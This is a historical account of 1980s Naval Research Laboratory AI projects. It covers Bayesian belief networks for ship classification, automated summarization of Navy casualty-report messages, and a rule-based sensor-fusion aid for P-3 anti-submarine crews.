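Booker and Hota rebuilt the part that handled views from above as a belief network, using a method by Judea Pearl and Jin Kim. Each node in a belief network is an uncertain quantity with several possible values, such as a stern shape that may be square, round or tapered, and the links show which quantities directly affect which others. When evidence arrives at one node, its neighbors update their probabilities and pass the change on until the probabilities stop changing. The new version needed 36 nodes and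 35 links, down from 181 and 297. It was no more accurate, putting the correct class first on the same 39 images, but it gave the staff a model they could understand and change.

They then turned the method into a general program, the Bayesian Reasoning Tool (BaRT). Booker, Hota and Ramsey (1989) argued in *BaRT* that early designers had been wrong to think they could simply add uncertainty to if-then rules, because uncertain explanations compete. If a bright spot on a radar picture could be a mast or a gun, new evidence that it is a mast should make the gun less likely, even though the spot hasn't changed. Rules that work in isolation handle this badly, while a belief network includes the connection between explanations from the start. Other developers later used BaRT in systems for tracking targets and managing antisubmarine warfare.

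Ship recognition was still limited to small examples. Musman and Chang (1993), in *A Study of Scaling Issues in Bayesian Belief Networks for Ship Classification*, noted that the pilot networks had compared only 10 to 12 types, while the world had more than 640 classes of warship. Even one feature could give a network too many possibilities to handle. Observers can sometimes identify a ship at night by the positions of its lit portholes, but some portholes may be dark and an open hatch can look like another porthole. With six observations and two possible false ones, there are 846 explanations to list. Musman and Chang found a way to get the same best explanation with only 16 possibilities at each node, and proposed identifying ships in stages, from broad types down to individual classes.

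### Moving prototypes into use

Davis and colleagues wrote that the Center had decided early to build reusable tools, or shells, each for one type of problem, because no commercial product was fully satisfactory for fault finding or for classification under uncertainty. Franklin had described the same gap in the market in 1984. The decision made the programs more useful to other groups, but they took much more work to finish. A shell needs manuals, clear code and screens that an engineer with little knowledge of AI can use, while a demonstration only has to work for the person who wrote it. For FIS, this extra work took far more time than the staff had expected. They thought the screens for entering knowledge could "make or break" a shell with the engineers who used it.

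The staff had also underestimated how much time supporting users would take. They gave early versions of BaRT to a few outside groups, whose requests for help and small improvements slowed the program's development. The staff still thought this was worthwhile because these users were experienced designers who found bugs and suggested good features. SAMUEL, a later program that learned decision rules by practicing in a simulation, had a full user's guide by the time the staff gave recent versions to selected testers.

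Long-term support was harder to arrange. A research laboratory couldn't maintain software for years, so the staff tried to pass FIS to another Navy laboratory that worked more directly for the fleet. They trained its people in two-day workshops and brought some of them to NRL for several months, but the other laboratory had funding problems and the transfer failed. The staff also considered distributing software through a center that the University of Georgia ran for NASA, and developing it jointly with companies. Both options raised unresolved questions about patents, licenses and liability, and none of NRL's agreements with industry had yet covered software. Davis and colleagues suggested assigning people specifically to transfer work or paying a contractor to do it, since the researchers who wrote a program might not be the best people to manage its move into use.

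## Reading Navy messages and combining sensor reports

The Center had three kinds of project in June 1984: expert systems, natural language (ordinary written or spoken English), and distributed problem solving, in which several semi-independent programs cooperate on one problem. Elaine Marsh told the intelligence committee about a program that read messages about broken equipment. Y. T. Chen described a system that would help an aircraft crew hunt submarines.

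### Casualty reports

A ship sends a casualty report when its crew can't repair a piece of equipment within 48 hours. The first report is due within 24 hours of the breakdown, and updates follow. *Automatic Processing of Navy Message Narrative* (Marsh, Froscher and colleagues, 1985) reprinted one from August 1982 about a high-frequency radio transmitter. The report went to ten addressees, with a copy to an eleventh. Fixed fields gave the type of transmitter, the effect on the ship's readiness, the expected repair date and the parts on order. The report ended with a paragraph of clipped English about what the crew had found.

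A program could copy the fixed fields into a database, but the paragraph was much harder to process. Marsh's group chose casualty reports because they contained real English on a narrow subject and showed the Navy which ships were ready to fight.

The Navy had two uses for such a program. At the headquarters of the Atlantic surface forces in Norfolk, Virginia, each report had to reach the right people. At the Naval Sea Systems Command, contractors read the paragraphs and cut each to an extract of at most 60 characters, according to Di Benigno (1988), in *Issues in the TERSE Project*. The command wanted the extracts so it could spot types of equipment that kept failing.

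In *Applied Computational Linguistics in Perspective*, NRL's Johnson and Bachenko called the field "a leading contender for real world applications" and said the laboratory was especially interested in automated message systems. The neighboring Computer Science and Systems Branch shared the work on casualty reports with the Center, which is why both units had message processing among their subjects. The Office of Naval Research helped pay for this work, although the Center's 1984 slides do not list it among the sponsors.

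Naomi Sager of New York University had first described the method in 1972, and her group had used it to turn medical records into tables. It works because people writing about a narrow subject mention only a few kinds of things and a few relations among them. By May 1983 the university and the Center had applied it to medical summaries and equipment failures, according to *Understanding narrative in messages and reports* (1983). Ralph Grishman of New York University worked on the Navy version, as did Henry Hamburger, who also had a post at George Mason University. The Center's charter had called for this sort of exchange.

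### Turning English into a table

Suppose a supply ship in the Atlantic Fleet reports a broken radio. This message is invented. Its fixed fields identify the ship, give an equipment code beginning with Q, for electronics, and request technical assistance. Its paragraph reads:

> Regulator circuit is inhibiting relay. Antenna was checked by technician. Antenna good.

The program first parses each sentence, working out its grammatical structure. In the first sentence, "circuit" is the subject, "regulator" describes it, and "relay" is the object. The grammar also has to accept fragments such as "Antenna good", which has no verb. Marsh's group had to change the university's grammar very little, because most of the fragments in casualty reports also occurred in medical ones.

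Parsing also settles the meaning of some ambiguous words. In the 1982 message, the crew wrote that voltages to the "IF stage are in excess of 10 volts", where "IF" stood for "intermediate frequency". The parser could rule out the ordinary word "if", because "stage" would then have to be the subject of "are", and "stage" is singular and "are" is plural.

Next the program rewrites every sentence as a simple active statement. It turns passive sentences around and supplies missing verbs:

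- regulator circuit inhibit relay
- technician check antenna
- antenna be good

The program then moves the words into a table. The 1985 version had 13 categories of information, including parts, repairs, electrical signals and the status of equipment. A word that connects two statements or two parts, such as "inhibit", gets its own row between them. The program leaves out the verb "be" because it adds no information.

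| Row | Connective | Organization or person | Part | Investigation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | regulator circuit | | |
| 2 | inhibit | | | | |
| 3 | | | relay | | |
| 4 | | technician | antenna | check | |
| 5 | | | antenna | | good |

Real messages were longer. Ten sentences from the 1982 report filled 43 rows.

### Choosing the readers and writing the summary

Production rules, written in a language called OPS-5, then decide who receives the message. One set of rules for the Norfolk headquarters amounted to this:

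> IF the ship is in the Atlantic Fleet AND the equipment code begins with Q AND (the ship is a combatant OR it requests technical assistance), THEN send the message to the Combat Systems Group.

The invented supply ship is not a combatant, but it has asked for technical assistance, so the group receives its message. The program could have decided this from the fixed fields alone. The English text mattered more when the choice of desk depended on whom the ship had asked for help, because crews usually wrote that in a sentence.

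The summarizer uses only the table made from the English text. Its first rules draw inferences from that table. "Inhibit" is on a list of words about impairment, so the program marks the relay as "bad" and the connection as causal. Another rule marks the regulator circuit as bad too, because it caused something else to go bad. This is a sensible guess about a casualty report, but it can be wrong, because a protective circuit that shuts off an amplifier to save it is working properly.

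The second kind of rule rates each row. A row gets points if it describes something bad, and more if that thing is a cause, because people who buy equipment need to know why it fails. It also gets points if it is about an assembly, which is larger than a single component but smaller than a whole radio. If each reason were worth one point, the regulator circuit would score three, the relay one and the antenna zero. Other rules exclude statements that are too general to be useful.

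The last rules pick the row with the highest score, so the summary is "regulator circuit: bad" and leaves out that the antenna works. The two applications together needed only 63 production rules, while the parser had about 15,000 lines of code.

### How well it worked

Marsh, Hamburger and Grishman presented the summarizer in *A Production Rule System for Message Summarization* at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's conference in August 1984, less than two months after the committee's visit. The 1985 report has detailed results.

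The group began with 26 messages about electronic equipment, containing 109 sentences. The program parsed 92 of them, or 84 percent. But a good summary required the program to process every sentence in a message correctly, and it did so for only 12 of the 26 messages. The success rate was lower for whole messages because errors add up. If each sentence has an 84 percent chance of success, a four-sentence message has only about a 50 percent chance of being processed without an error.

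The group debugged the programs on those 12 messages and then compared the summarizer with the contractors on 12 others. The published examples from the second set concern a ship's starting air compressor, a mechanical device, so the test probably also showed whether the method worked on a new kind of equipment. The contractors had extracted 15 statements, and Marsh and colleagues counted 10 that matched the program's. For 10 of the 12 messages, the program chose at least one of the contractors' statements.

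However, the program at first failed on 9 of the 36 sentences, so the staff reworded those and reran them. The comparison was therefore a fair test of the summarizing rules but not of the whole system.

In one of the two outright misses, the staff had left a word off a list, so the program did not recognize a sign of trouble. In the other, a crew had attributed a loss of oil pressure to a "wiped" (worn) bearing. The contractor extracted the loss of pressure, while the program selected the bearing. Anyone trying to prevent the next failure would probably prefer the program's answer.

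In June 1984 Marsh planned to use the system to control how crews entered messages and to make it more robust, that is, better able to handle sentences that broke its rules or had more than one possible meaning. In 1985 the group still considered the lack of robustness perhaps the most important obstacle to practical use. Improving the program's grammar would help only slowly, so the group wanted to analyze each message while its sender was still at the keyboard and could answer questions. *NOMAD* (Granger, Meyers and colleagues, 1983) had described the same approach in a program for another Navy laboratory.

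### Why casualty reports stayed difficult

By May 1988 a later version of the project, called TERSE, could parse all 172 sentences in a set of 46 messages about air compressors, after the staff had edited 18 of them by hand. That was better than in 1985, but the staff had developed the grammar for these messages, and new ones would probably have been harder to parse.

Kathryn Di Benigno, who worked on TERSE for the contractor JAYCOR, thought the table itself was part of the problem. One crew had written that a drive shaft "sheared all internal gear teeth from drive adapter hub". Each row had room for only one part, so the program had to treat "shear" as a connective and put the shaft and the teeth in separate rows. Neither row was a complete statement by itself, and the program omitted the hub. Di Benigno proposed organizing the information around each verb, with labeled places for what caused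 the damage and what was damaged.

The amount of knowledge the program needed about equipment was a bigger obstacle. The staff had needed about 150 units of knowledge to describe one air compressor, and a ship has thousands of pieces of equipment, many of which change over time. The program for reading messages therefore faced the same knowledge acquisition bottleneck as programs for repairing equipment.

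Di Benigno also questioned the purpose of the summaries, arguing that the 60-character extracts probably dated from a time when databases could not handle long passages of text. A program that could read the whole paragraph might as well look for patterns of failure directly. This was a strong objection, because the Center had measured its success by how closely the program imitated the contractors. Imitating them was a useful test, but a modest goal for a program that did so much grammatical analysis.

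There is no sign that the Navy put the system into regular use, but it remained interested in the problem. *The TACITUS System*, by Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, describes a series of Navy-sponsored workshops, starting in June 1987, for evaluating programs that understood text. The second workshop, in June 1989, used naval operations reports full of jargon, spelling mistakes and missing punctuation.

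### Combining sensors on the P-3

Chen's project dealt with evidence from several instruments at once. The P-3 is a four-engine patrol aircraft. Its crew drops sonobuoys, floating devices that pick up underwater sound. The acoustic operators pass bearings and times to the tactical coordinator, the officer who decides whether the crew has detected a submarine and when to start pinning down its position.

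According to the Intelligence Research & Development Council's minutes, Chen's system would address sensor use, threat assessment, weapon deployment, situation description and mission planning. *Studies and Application of Adaptive Decision Aiding in Anti-Submarine Warfare* describes an earlier aid for the same officer that covered only the choice of a pattern for dropping sonobuoys. The aid learned how a coordinator made decisions and then recommended what to do. Its developers had fitted it into a P-3C simulator, and the instructors had received it well.

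Chen divided the system's knowledge into two levels. Object-level knowledge consisted of facts, rules of thumb and judgments about sensors and targets. Meta-level knowledge determined the order in which the program applied the object-level rules. Two invented rules illustrate the difference:

> Object level: IF a sonobuoy picks up a steady engine tone AND the radar shows no ship nearby, THEN suspect a submarine.
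>
> Meta level: IF the crew has just lost contact with the target, THEN apply the rules for searching before the rules for choosing a weapon.

The meta-level rule determines what the program considers next, much as an experienced coordinator would stop thinking about torpedoes once the target had vanished. It contains no information about what a submarine sounds like. Keeping it separate from the rules about sensors lets a programmer change the order of work without rewriting those rules.

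The plan called for a hierarchy of programs. Each "sensor specialist" would handle one sensor, and above them a "platform specialist" (the platform being the aircraft or ship that carried the sensors) would combine their results and could send requests back down. For example, if the acoustic specialist detected a possible submarine to the north, the platform specialist might direct the radar specialist to search there for a periscope. The minutes don't describe how the platform specialist would resolve conflicting results or determine whether two sensors had picked up the same object, which were probably the hardest parts of the job.

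Chen had concluded by June 1984 that OPS-5 was not flexible enough for the meta-level rules. When several rules match at once, OPS-5 chooses one by a built-in procedure that favors rules matching the newest facts, then more specific rules. A programmer can influence the order by adding facts, such as "now searching", and making each rule check for them. But this scatters the instructions about order among the rules about submarines, which defeats the purpose of having two levels.

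Marsh's group used the same language without reporting this difficulty. Its summarizer always drew inferences, rated the rows and then picked the best one, whereas Chen's program had to reorder its steps as the hunt changed. The message project also chose another language later. JAYCOR (1988) reported that its staff had selected YAPS, a University of Maryland system, to represent knowledge about casualty reports.

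Chen hoped to finish the knowledge base by the end of the summer of 1984 and give a demonstration by the end of the year, on computers that LMI built for the AI language Lisp. One of NRL's four P-3 aircraft was still equipped for hunting submarines in 1983, according to the Naval Research Laboratory's Fact Book, and would have been suitable for later trials, though nothing connects it with Chen's project. The staff hoped to extend the approach to a destroyer, a submarine combat system and eventually battle groups.

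No record of the demonstration has been found. In its 1988 report on almost three years of contract work for the Center and other NRL offices, JAYCOR said only that its staff had investigated the feasibility of combining information from several sensors. The company was reporting on its own tasks, so it could have left out a demonstration by the Center's staff. But if a working P-3 system had existed by the end of 1984, a contractor studying the same problem would probably have started from it.
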